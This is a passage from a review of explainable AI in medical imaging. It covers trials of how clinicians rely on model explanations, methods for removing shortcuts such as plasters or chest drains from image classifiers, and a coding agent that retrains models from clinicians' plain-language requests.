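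For a yes-or-no diagnosis, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Numerical estimates have no sharp line between right and wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model with the clinician's own first estimate. Let y be the true value, m the model's estimate, and p₁ and p₂ the clinician's estimates before and after seeing it. The clinician relied on the model if

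|p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|

and had good reason to do so if the model was closer to the truth:

|m − y| < |p₁ − y|

Reliance is appropriate if both inequalities hold or neither does. If only the first holds, the clinician relied too much, and if only the second holds, too little. The weight of advice measures how far the clinician moved:

weight of advice = (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m)

Suppose a sonographer estimates a pregnancy at 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24, and changes the answer to 23. The weight of advice is 3/4. The change counts as appropriate if the true age is 23.5 weeks and as over-reliance if it is 20.5. This definition of over-reliance can be too strict. If the true age is 21.5 weeks and the sonographer changes the answer to exactly 21.5, the change still counts as over-reliance because the first estimate was closer to the truth than the model's.

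### A trial with deliberately biased models

The most direct test is a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, described in Medical Xpress' *Study finds clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023). In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician was asked to judge two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw attribution maps on the chest X-rays.

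One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body-mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. The maps gave clues to these faults. For the heart-failure model, they highlighted body fat, a member of the team told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). For the pneumonia model, they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example in which some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs.

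Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. With one, it was:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and attribution maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the maps recovered only 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even the upper limit of the interval is less than two thirds of the lost accuracy.

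According to Jabbour, clinicians can miss a fault because they have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A map that highlights fat or bone exposes the fault only to someone who realises that the model may be estimating weight or age, and that this is a poor basis for the diagnosis. Clinicians also have some reason to ignore a strange map, because maps often miss what the model has detected, as Saporta's team found with tubes and other devices. Jabbour's participants saw only three cases from a biased model, so they had little chance to notice that it treated all elderly patients alike.

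### Naming the features of a skin lesion

An attribution map highlights an area of the image, but the clinician has to guess which features in that area affected the model's prediction. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation that removes some of this guesswork. The classifier detects features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of a lesion, and predicts melanoma if at least two signs of melanoma are present. The explanation names these features and outlines them on the image.

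In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and harmless moles first alone, then with the model's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. Predictions raised their balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Explanations raised it only to 73.2%, which was not a significant improvement. But the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the model's by 18%.

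The clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This second increase was not significant, but an explanation that helps people catch errors should reduce agreement when the model is wrong.

When clinicians and the model both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians tended to trust the model more if it had named the same features they had, although the correlation was weak (0.23). Clinicians therefore seem to trust plausible explanations, which a faulty model can also give. The explanations also included a calibrated measure of the model's certainty, which is a more useful warning, but average trust on a ten-point scale was almost the same when the model was confident (6.95) as when it was not (6.96).

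In a later study by the same group, Chanda and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists and found that balanced accuracy did rise with explanations, from 79.9% to 82.7%, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.29). Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain is roughly one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

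The team suggests that the result may have differed because the classifier was more accurate, the participants did not have to rate their confidence and trust, and they saw only the model's highest-confidence explanation. Chance could also account for much of the difference between gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points. The dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with explanations the second time, so practice may have contributed.

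The eye tracking suggests that clinicians look harder mainly when they disagree with the model. With predictions alone, they fixed their gaze on 14.2 points per case when they agreed with the model and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. For wrong predictions, the number of fixations did not differ significantly with and without explanations.

### Sonographers and a prototype model

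Nicolson and colleagues tested a third kind of explanation, prototypes, on nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. Their model, adapted from the prototype network ProtoPNet, estimates fetal age from an ultrasound image of the head. The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, first without help, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and the most important prototypes. They normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of them had trained to judge age by eye.

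The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates and to 14.3 with explanations, though the second drop was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of images, which was also not significant.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Explanations reduced the error of six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and increased that of the other four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. That person's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Neither case suggests much skill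 at telling good estimates from bad ones, since anything that persuades users to agree with a model much better than they are will make them more accurate.

Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve (the correlation between their ratings and the change in error was −0.74), but nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. Prototypes that bore no obvious relation to the image put some participants off. By the end of the study, the group's average comfort with using such algorithms in practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

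### Comparing trust, confidence and accuracy

The table shows what changed when researchers added explanations to predictions:

| | Skin lesions, 116 clinicians | Skin lesions, eye tracking | Fetal age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.9 points, not significant | +2.8 points | Error down 1.4 days, not significant |
| Confidence | +12% | Not measured | +0.06 on a five-point scale |
| Trust | +18% | Not measured | −0.3 on a five-point scale, not significant |

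Confidence rose in both studies that measured it, although the increase among the sonographers was tiny and may reflect practice. The trust results conflict, probably because the dermatology explanations used familiar terms, whereas the sonographers had to interpret visual comparisons that did not match how they work. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they do not match the user's own reasoning. Clinicians may therefore trust a faulty model or distrust a sound one, depending on how familiar its reasons are.

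Clinicians can become more accurate with a model's help even if they can't detect its errors, because their accuracy depends on how often the model is right in the cases they see. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it would have got a perfect score. Only studies that include wrong advice and report the results for it separately can show whether an explanation helps people reject it. Nicolson and colleagues cite one such study on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

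The evidence on expertise is also inconsistent. In the first dermatology study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2), and those who rarely used it lost the most. The eye-tracking study found no such relation, but it measured years of practice rather than experience of dermoscopy. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of X-rays with the opposite pattern, in which explanations helped non-experts in the task but did not significantly help experts.

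*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several of them, explanations based on examples or concepts were associated with better results on both subjective and objective measures. Attribution maps more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. The studies differed in task, model and participants as well as type of explanation, and the reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile. They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

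### What clinicians say they want

Preference surveys are easier to run than controlled studies, but they don't measure whether clinicians can detect a faulty model. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024) showed 54 medical professionals ten images of the bowel with maps from Grad-CAM and SHAP. Participants generally preferred Grad-CAM, although their agreement with each other was only slightly above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.049, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model was confident but wrong in two of the ten cases. Because the survey asked which map was more helpful, it could not show whether either map revealed these mistakes.

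*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) included a small test of this kind. The study surveyed 33 doctors and medical students (15% were students) about eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Most participants (88%) agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis. Their favourite explanation was a box around the finding with a written report, which scored 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. Heatmaps scored 2.73, lower than no explanation (3.24).

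The participants also saw one correct and one false diagnosis with each kind of explanation. Across all kinds, 50% trusted the false diagnoses. They made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps, but even with their favourite combination, 32% of diagnoses were false and 20% partly false. One false case per kind is too few to rank the explanations, since some cases may have been harder. The 50% figure also does not show that explanations caused the trust, but the results suggest that doctors can like an explanation and still be misled when it accompanies a wrong answer.

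### Gastroenterologists as auditors

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) reports what five experienced gastroenterologists thought of several of the methods described earlier, applied to a model that classified endoscopy images as normal or abnormal. Four of the five were positive about receiving explanations, but they disagreed about which kind. The doctors found Grad-CAM easy to read. CRP maps, which show one concept at a time, contained more information, and several doctors considered this a drawback during a procedure. Participants found PCX's prototypes unintuitive but saw their value for developing models. One doctor wanted no explanations during procedures and thought they would be more useful to scientists. The team concluded that the methods were not ready for the clinic but could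 help developers.

The same study shows how a reassuring explanation can be wrong. Three of the five doctors liked the TCAV scores, which matched medical expectations by indicating that the model relied on polyps and not on instruments. A doctor who relied on these scores would have had no reason to look for a shortcut, but the CRP maps suggested that the model used instruments as a sign of a normal bowel. The researchers tested this by pasting insertion tubes into images that had none. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones. Some pasted tubes may have hidden part of a lesion, but the result fits the suspected shortcut.

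### Validation or explanation

One of the sonographers wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues have defended a similar position. Nicolson and colleagues quote their call for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct route to the goals of explainability. Jabbour's study supports this view. Testing the biased pneumonia model on patients over 80 who did not have pneumonia would have exposed the fault quickly, but showing clinicians its attribution maps gave them little measurable protection.

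Chanda's team replied in the 2024 study that validation is important but that clinicians also need to understand a model's reasoning if their trust is to be justified. Their results show that trust increased, but they don't show that it became better justified, since agreement with the model rose at least as much when the model was wrong. A stronger argument for explanations at the bedside is that validation measures only average performance. A model that is right for 95% of patients is wrong for the other 5%, and the clinician needs to know whether a particular patient is among them. Explanations could in principle help identify those patients, but the studies so far give little evidence that they do.

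The case for explanations is stronger when the users audit and repair models. Validation can test only the groups of patients that someone has thought to separate, such as those with and without chest drains. An explanation can suggest which group to examine next, as CRP did with the instruments, and researchers can then check the suggestion with an experiment. Nicolson's thesis argues that researchers should judge an explanation method by its usefulness to a specified user, such as an engineer debugging a model or a clinician diagnosing a patient.

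The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interpret the systems' output correctly. Nicolson and colleagues object that this requirement assumes explanations will improve oversight, when explanations made some sonographers less accurate. They suggest that regulators may also need to assess how well explanations support different users. Such an assessment would have to include cases where the model is wrong.

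Auditing still needs clinicians, but it gives them a better chance of finding a model's faults than bedside use does. In the endoscopy study, doctors viewed groups of predictions together and noticed that polyps stained with blue dye formed a separate cluster. One pointed out that computer tools often struggle when a polyp's appearance changes during a procedure and may count the same polyp several times. The cluster suggested that this model had the same weakness, which a map of a single image would not have shown.

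## Changing a model in response to clinicians' objections

Suppose a dermatologist inspects a melanoma classifier's explanations and objects that "it is looking at the plaster". The objection is medically sound, but a network has no setting for plasters. Someone has to turn the sentence into something a developer can use, such as outlines of the plasters or a list of the photographs that contain them. In a model with readable parts, the clinician can redraw a curve or overwrite a finding. For an ordinary network, there are several options:

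| Option | What people supply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the training images and retrain | The photographs with plasters, or plasters to paste onto others | All the weights |
| Penalise gradients on the plaster | An outline of each plaster | The weights, through a short period of extra training |
| Remove the plaster direction | Photographs labelled as with or without a plaster | The activations, while the model runs |
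| Penalise sensitivity to the plaster direction | The same labels | The weights, through extra training |
| Instruct a coding agent | A request in plain language | Whatever the agent decides to change |

Retraining on edited images worked better than pruning in the SemanticLens audit. But retraining requires the full training set and can take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for less demanding corrections.

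### Penalising gradients inside a marked region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a method called Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) in 2017. It adds a penalty to the training loss if the loss is sensitive to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant:

L = L_class + λ ‖∇ₓL_class ∘ M‖²

L_class is the usual classification loss. The mask M is 1 on the plaster and 0 elsewhere, ∘ multiplies the mask and the gradient pixel by pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an image has three pixels with gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, and the plaster covers the third. The mask removes the first two values, so the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network less sensitive to the third pixel, and the network can still use the other two.

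In this version, the penalty can almost disappear when the model is confident and correct. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the weighted sum multiplied by the difference between the score and the label. If a plaster leads the model to a score of 0.99 when the label is 1, that difference is only −0.01, so the penalty is tiny even if the model depends entirely on the plaster.

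Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, used the gradient of the predicted class's score S instead, taken before the final conversion to a probability. They also divided by the overall size of the gradient, because gradients in deep networks vary greatly:

penalty = (|∇ₓS| · M) / (‖∇ₓS‖ ‖M‖)

With the same three gradients, the penalty is 0.4 / 0.67 = 0.60. It would be 0 if the plaster's gradient were 0. A related method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), penalises the plaster's contribution to the score, which it tracks through the network's computation instead of measuring with gradients.

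All of these penalties require someone to outline the unwanted feature in the image, so they suit plasters and rulers but not a colour shift that affects the whole photograph.

### Removing a concept direction

Class Artefact Compensation (ClArC) corrects a model through its activations, so people need to supply only labels for which images contain a plaster. Developers use these to calculate a concept direction h of length 1. The projective version, P-ClArC, then changes the activations a of every new image while the model runs:

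a′ = a − [h · (a − m)] h

Here m is the average activation of images without plasters. After the change, every image's activation has the same component along the plaster direction as m. If that component is zero, the formula becomes a′ = a − (h · a)h.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and a photograph has activations (2, 1). Its plaster score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing the direction gives

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

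The new plaster score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the correction worked as intended.

But suppose the first unit also responds to a blue-white veil, a real sign of melanoma whose direction is (1, 0). The original activations consist of 1.25 units of plaster, which contribute (0.75, 1), and 1.25 units of veil, which contribute (1.25, 0). A perfect correction would leave (1.25, 0), but the actual correction leaves only 0.8 in the first unit, so more than a third of the evidence for the veil is lost. The same happens to a photograph with a veil and no plaster, because the two directions overlap and the correction removes the overlap.

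Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured this loss on ISIC2019, the collection of skin photographs used in the SemanticLens audit. They removed directions for plasters, skin markers and reflections. The reflection direction also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may help with the diagnosis. The team therefore tested a reactive version that removes a direction only under certain conditions, such as when a detector finds the artefact and the model predicts a class associated with it. The table gives accuracy in percent:

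| Network and test images | No correction | Removed from every image | Removed only if both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-18, reflection added | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16, reflection added | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection added | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

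The conditions prevented nearly all the damage to clean images, but they also removed much of the correction's benefit for VGG-16, probably because they often failed to trigger when a correction was needed. A clinician could also decide case by case whether to apply the correction, an option that Bareeva and colleagues listed but did not test.

Two other versions of ClArC train the model instead of editing its activations. Augmentive ClArC (a-ClArC) adds the plaster direction to the activations of all training images, so that it no longer distinguishes one diagnosis from another. RR-ClArC applies the idea of the gradient penalty to the direction:

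penalty = (∇ₐf · h)²

where f turns the layer's activations into the class score. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, so training pushes it towards zero.

### Reveal to Revise

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues combined these corrections with methods for finding shortcuts. Their procedure has four steps, which developers can repeat until they find no more faults:

1. Find a suspicious strategy, using SpRAy's clusters or CRP's pictures of what individual units respond to.
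2. Collect the affected images, calculate a concept direction and trace it back to the pixels to produce masks automatically.
3. Correct the model.
4. Measure its performance on ordinary and poisoned test sets, and the share of relevance that still falls on the artefact.

They applied it to ISIC2019 and to 12,611 hand X-rays of children. For the correction, they trained only the last fully connected layers, for ten passes through the data. To poison the skin test set, they cut plasters out of some photographs and pasted them onto others. The results for VGG-16 were:

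| Correction | Relevance on the plaster | F1, poisoned | F1, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 59.7 | 73.9 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 14.3% | 64.2 | 71.8 |
| CDEP | 23.7% | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| P-ClArC | 41.9% | 61.8 | 74.0 |
| a-ClArC | 42.8% | 62.4 | 70.3 |

The gradient penalty removed more than two thirds of the relevance on the plaster, but F1 on poisoned images rose by only 4.5 points and remained well below its value on original images. A pasted plaster can hide part of the lesion, so even a perfect correction might not close this gap. With a-ClArC, F1 on poisoned images rose by 2.7 points although relevance hardly changed, so a dermatologist who judged the corrections by their relevance maps would have thought it had failed.

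The team also wrote a caption onto 10% of the melanoma photographs in the training data, which created a much stronger shortcut. On images with the caption, VGG-16 had an F1 of only 7.7. The gradient penalty reduced relevance on the caption from 76.3% to 12.0%, but F1 rose only to 39.2, compared with 77.7 on original images. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues concluded that training the last layers was not enough for this network to learn another strategy. The same penalty raised ResNet-18's F1 from 39.0 to 70.4.

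On the hand X-rays, the models estimated bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. Radiographers had placed a lead "L" beside many of the hands to mark the left side. The dataset shows all hands at a similar size, so an X-ray of a small hand is enlarged more and its "L" looks bigger. The models used the size of the "L" to estimate age. CRP revealed this, but SpRAy produced no cluster for it. The gradient penalty had these effects:

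| Network | Relevance on the "L" | F1, poisoned | F1, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 29.6% → 9.6% | 61.4 → 66.1 | 76.6 → 77.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 23.3% → 16.4% | 65.5 → 67.4 | 72.5 → 71.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 35.1% → 24.0% | 69.5 → 71.2 | 75.0 → 74.9 |

The objection holds even though the size of the "L" is informative. The "L" shows how big the hand was before enlargement, and older children have bigger hands. But doctors use bone age partly to examine children who are unusually small or tall for their age, and a model that relied on hand size would probably make its worst errors on these children.

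Finally, the team corrected VGG-16 for skin markers, then plasters, then rulers, keeping the earlier penalties in place each time. After three rounds, relevance on rulers had fallen from 24.2% to 8.5%, and F1 on images with pasted rulers had risen from 60.5 to 64.0. F1 on the original images stayed almost unchanged at 74.0. Correcting for skin markers also reduced relevance on plasters, from 45.5% to 35.0%, perhaps because the model represented them with some of the same features. No new shortcuts appeared, but Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues warn that some might if developers retrained more of the network.

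### Results on more networks and data

The 2025 study by Pahde and colleagues whose searches for artefacts appeared earlier also tested corrections. Its artificial shortcuts were a black circle on melanoma photographs, a timestamp on endoscopy images, extra brightness on chest X-rays and a constant signal in ECGs. The table shows accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact:

| Network and artefact | No correction | Gradient penalty (RRR) | Direction penalty (RR-ClArC) | Direction removed (P-ClArC) |
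|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, circle | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.53 | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50, circle | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 0.44 | Not tested | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Vision transformer, circle | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
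| Vision transformer, brightness | 0.25 | Not tested | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The direction penalty worked best on ResNet50, where it restored most of the lost accuracy. On VGG16, the gradient penalty worked better for the two artefacts that have a location. Removing the direction from every image again did harm, lowering VGG16's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 0.85 to 0.42, below its accuracy on photographs with the circle. Removing it only under certain conditions kept accuracy on clean photographs at 0.84.

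The team could compute the masks for the gradient penalty from the concept direction instead of drawing them by hand. With the computed masks, VGG16's accuracy on images with the circle was 0.70 or 0.73, depending on the type of mask, compared with 0.73 with the true masks. ResNet50's accuracy dropped more, from 0.51 with the true masks to 0.44 or 0.43 with the computed ones.

The vision transformer is the clearest case of measured sensitivity improving while the model still depends on the artefact. The direction penalty reduced sensitivity to all three artefacts to 0.00, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was solved, but accuracy with the artefact present rose by at most 0.06. The penalty had probably made the model ignore the one direction that the team had calculated, while the artefact still affected the prediction through other directions.

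The ECG model showed the opposite mismatch. When the artificial signal was present, the gradient penalty reduced the model's false alarms for a thickened heart wall from 43% to 32%, even though the share of relevance on the affected second of the trace rose from 0.48 to 0.57. The direction penalty reduced false alarms to 9%, and removing the direction reduced them to 2%.

Gradient penalties, like input gradients, also fail once a score has reached its ceiling, because the gradient is zero even if the model relies on the plaster. A correction therefore needs to be tested by adding or removing the artefact and recording the predictions. It also needs tuning, as the best strength for the direction penalty ranged from 10 for the transformer to 5 trillion for ResNet50 on chest X-rays.

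### Clinicians who correct the explanations themselves

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what to correct. Explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting described in 2019, gives this job to the user:

1. The software shows a prediction with its explanation.
2. The user marks anything in the explanation that is wrong, such as relevance on a plaster.
3. The marks become training data, for example as masks for a gradient penalty.
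4. The model trains again and the software shows new explanations.

This suits a dermatologist, who can draw around a plaster in an image without understanding gradients. But Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues object that reviewing individual predictions takes too much time, so they preferred to look for patterns across a dataset.

*MEDebiaser* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce the work by choosing which images the physician sees. The system is for images with several diagnoses, where a model can confuse diseases that often occur together, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. The model first trains without marked regions. The system then ranks the images, and physicians correct the attribution maps only where the model seems biased. Further training combines the ordinary loss with a penalty for maps that differ from the corrections. In the team's evaluation, the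 system reduced bias and made collaboration with engineers more efficient. Engineers still monitor the model's performance on a separate screen, because a physician may be satisfied with the explanations even as the model becomes less useful.

Recording where radiologists look also saves effort, because they do not have to draw anything. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* trains a vision-language model on such recordings. The 2026 paper also compares the eye movements of five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest X-rays. For pneumothorax, they looked mostly at the top and outer edges of the lungs, where the escaped air usually collects. Their eye movements correlated only moderately, at 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. A model trained to match one radiologist's gaze would therefore learn some habits that the others do not share. Radiologists also look at things they then dismiss,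 so a gaze recording cannot show whether a chest drain they looked at influenced the diagnosis.

Training on regions that experts have marked can change the maps. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports large improvements in what it calls spatial faithfulness, without a significant loss of predictive performance. But a map that moves closer to an expert's outline is more plausible, and only a test such as deletion can show whether it is also more faithful.

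Some systems apply a clinician's correction only to the current patient. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025), a doctor can mark a region as spurious without naming what is in it, and the model recalculates its prediction without that region. In the case of the plaster, this would correct the prediction for one photograph but leave the shortcut in place for the next.

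*Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026) describes a similar system for radiologists. The model makes a diagnosis and also predicts something else about the image, which the radiologist can correct. The software calculates which internal features would bring that second prediction closer to the correction, strengthens them and recomputes the diagnosis. Accuracy improved without retraining. This matters because, according to the paper, products in clinical use are not allowed to keep learning from their users. In some cases, the model relied too heavily on the feedback and the diagnosis did not improve.

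A middle course is for experts to judge the concepts and developers to retrain the model. In *Beyond Explanation*, the team changed one concept at a time to see which affected the prediction, and asked domain experts whether those concepts were medically valid. The team then generated altered examples and trained the model further on them. Performance stayed the same or occasionally improved.

### A request to a coding agent

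Clinicians can now also have a model changed by describing what they want. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this built at University Hospital Aachen. A clinician writes a request in ordinary language, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 turns it into a task description for the clinician to check. The agent, which never has access to the test data, then writes the code, trains a first model and tries up to 30 changes, keeping only those that improve a measure fixed in advance.

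One clinician asked for a pneumothorax model that did not depend on chest drains. The clinician based this objection on clinical knowledge of when patients receive drains, not on an explanation of a model.

The NIH-CXR14 training images had no drain labels. The agent suggested training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset, and the clinician agreed. The detector found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The agent used the detector's output to balance the training images, so that pneumothorax and drains were no longer correlated, and to penalise the network for encoding information about drains. It also added two general techniques against overfitting.

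On the internal test set, the partial correlation between pneumothorax predictions and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. A partial correlation leaves out the association explained by a third variable, here presumably the true diagnosis. The share of false alarms with drains in the image fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. The share of missed cases without a drain fell from 84% to 32%.

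AUROC on images without drains rose in every cohort, including these three:

| Test images | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

These gains are large for the patients who matter most, but the agent's general techniques against overfitting may account for part of them. The detector also produced the drain labels for the test images, and nobody checked them by hand. If the detector fails to recognize a kind of tube common in Nagoya, for example, both the correction and the measurement could miss it.

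The new model is also far from ready for emergency use. In its guidance for clinicians, the agent reported that the model finds about 60% of pneumothoraces at its default threshold, 68% in images without drains and 55% in images with them. The agent also noted that a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, which seems to call for a lower threshold. It warned against using the model for patients who already have a drain.

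Other clinicians asked for changes that could not be expressed as a mask or concept direction. One wanted a second reader for pneumothorax that would rarely interrupt. The agent added a stricter threshold, which reduced false alerts from 2.59% to 0.71% of normal lung tops in X-rays from Aachen. The agent also questioned some requests. When a clinician asked for outlines of the heart's chambers on chest X-rays, it explained that the chambers' boundaries are hard to see and recommended judging the model mainly on the outline of the whole heart.

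The system required little effort from clinicians. The median wait for a first working model was 19.1 minutes for simple requests and 16.9 minutes for complex ones, and the later rounds of training did not involve them. Six clinicians tried the system, and all of them found communication efficient and agreed that the agent had understood their goals. They were more cautious about using the resulting models on patients, and three said the models needed extensive external testing first. The study did not compare the system with an ordinary development team.

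Such an agent makes it much easier to act on an objection, but someone still has to raise it. Drains are a well-known shortcut, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced clinicians can find others hard to recognise. They suggest that agents could search for these shortcuts before development starts. The methods for clustering cases and labelling units would suit that search.

### When the objection is wrong

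A model that is updated whenever a clinician corrects it will also learn from the clinician's mistakes. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, considers this problem for models that outline organs and lesions. An update based on one correction can change the model's behaviour far beyond the region that the clinician edited, so Zhu argues that being able to reverse updates matters more than making them quickly. Zhu also argues that the model should keep a correction for future patients only if different readers make the same one. Because Zhu treats clinicians' attention as the scarcest resource, the paper recommends that a system ask for help only when the answer is likely to improve the result. Zhu reports no experiments testing these proposals, but they would apply equally to a dermatologist marking plasters.

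A clinician's correct observation can also lead to a bad change to the model. A dermatologist may notice that a classifier responds to brown spots around a mole and ask for the skin outside the lesion to be masked. But brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, so the mask could remove useful evidence as well as irrelevant features such as plasters. Penalising all unfamiliar features would be riskier still. If the researchers in the Alzheimer's study had penalised everything except methylation, they would have removed the fragment-length signal before anyone could find out whether it was real.

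Before removing a disputed feature, developers can check it by adapting the matched-pairs test that Sharma used for age in glaucoma models. If erasing the feature lowers performance even among matched patients, the correction is also removing evidence of disease, and the developers need a more precise direction or mask. The test is difficult to run for plasters because public photograph collections contain almost no melanomas beside a plaster. Someone would have to take new photographs or paste plasters into existing ones.
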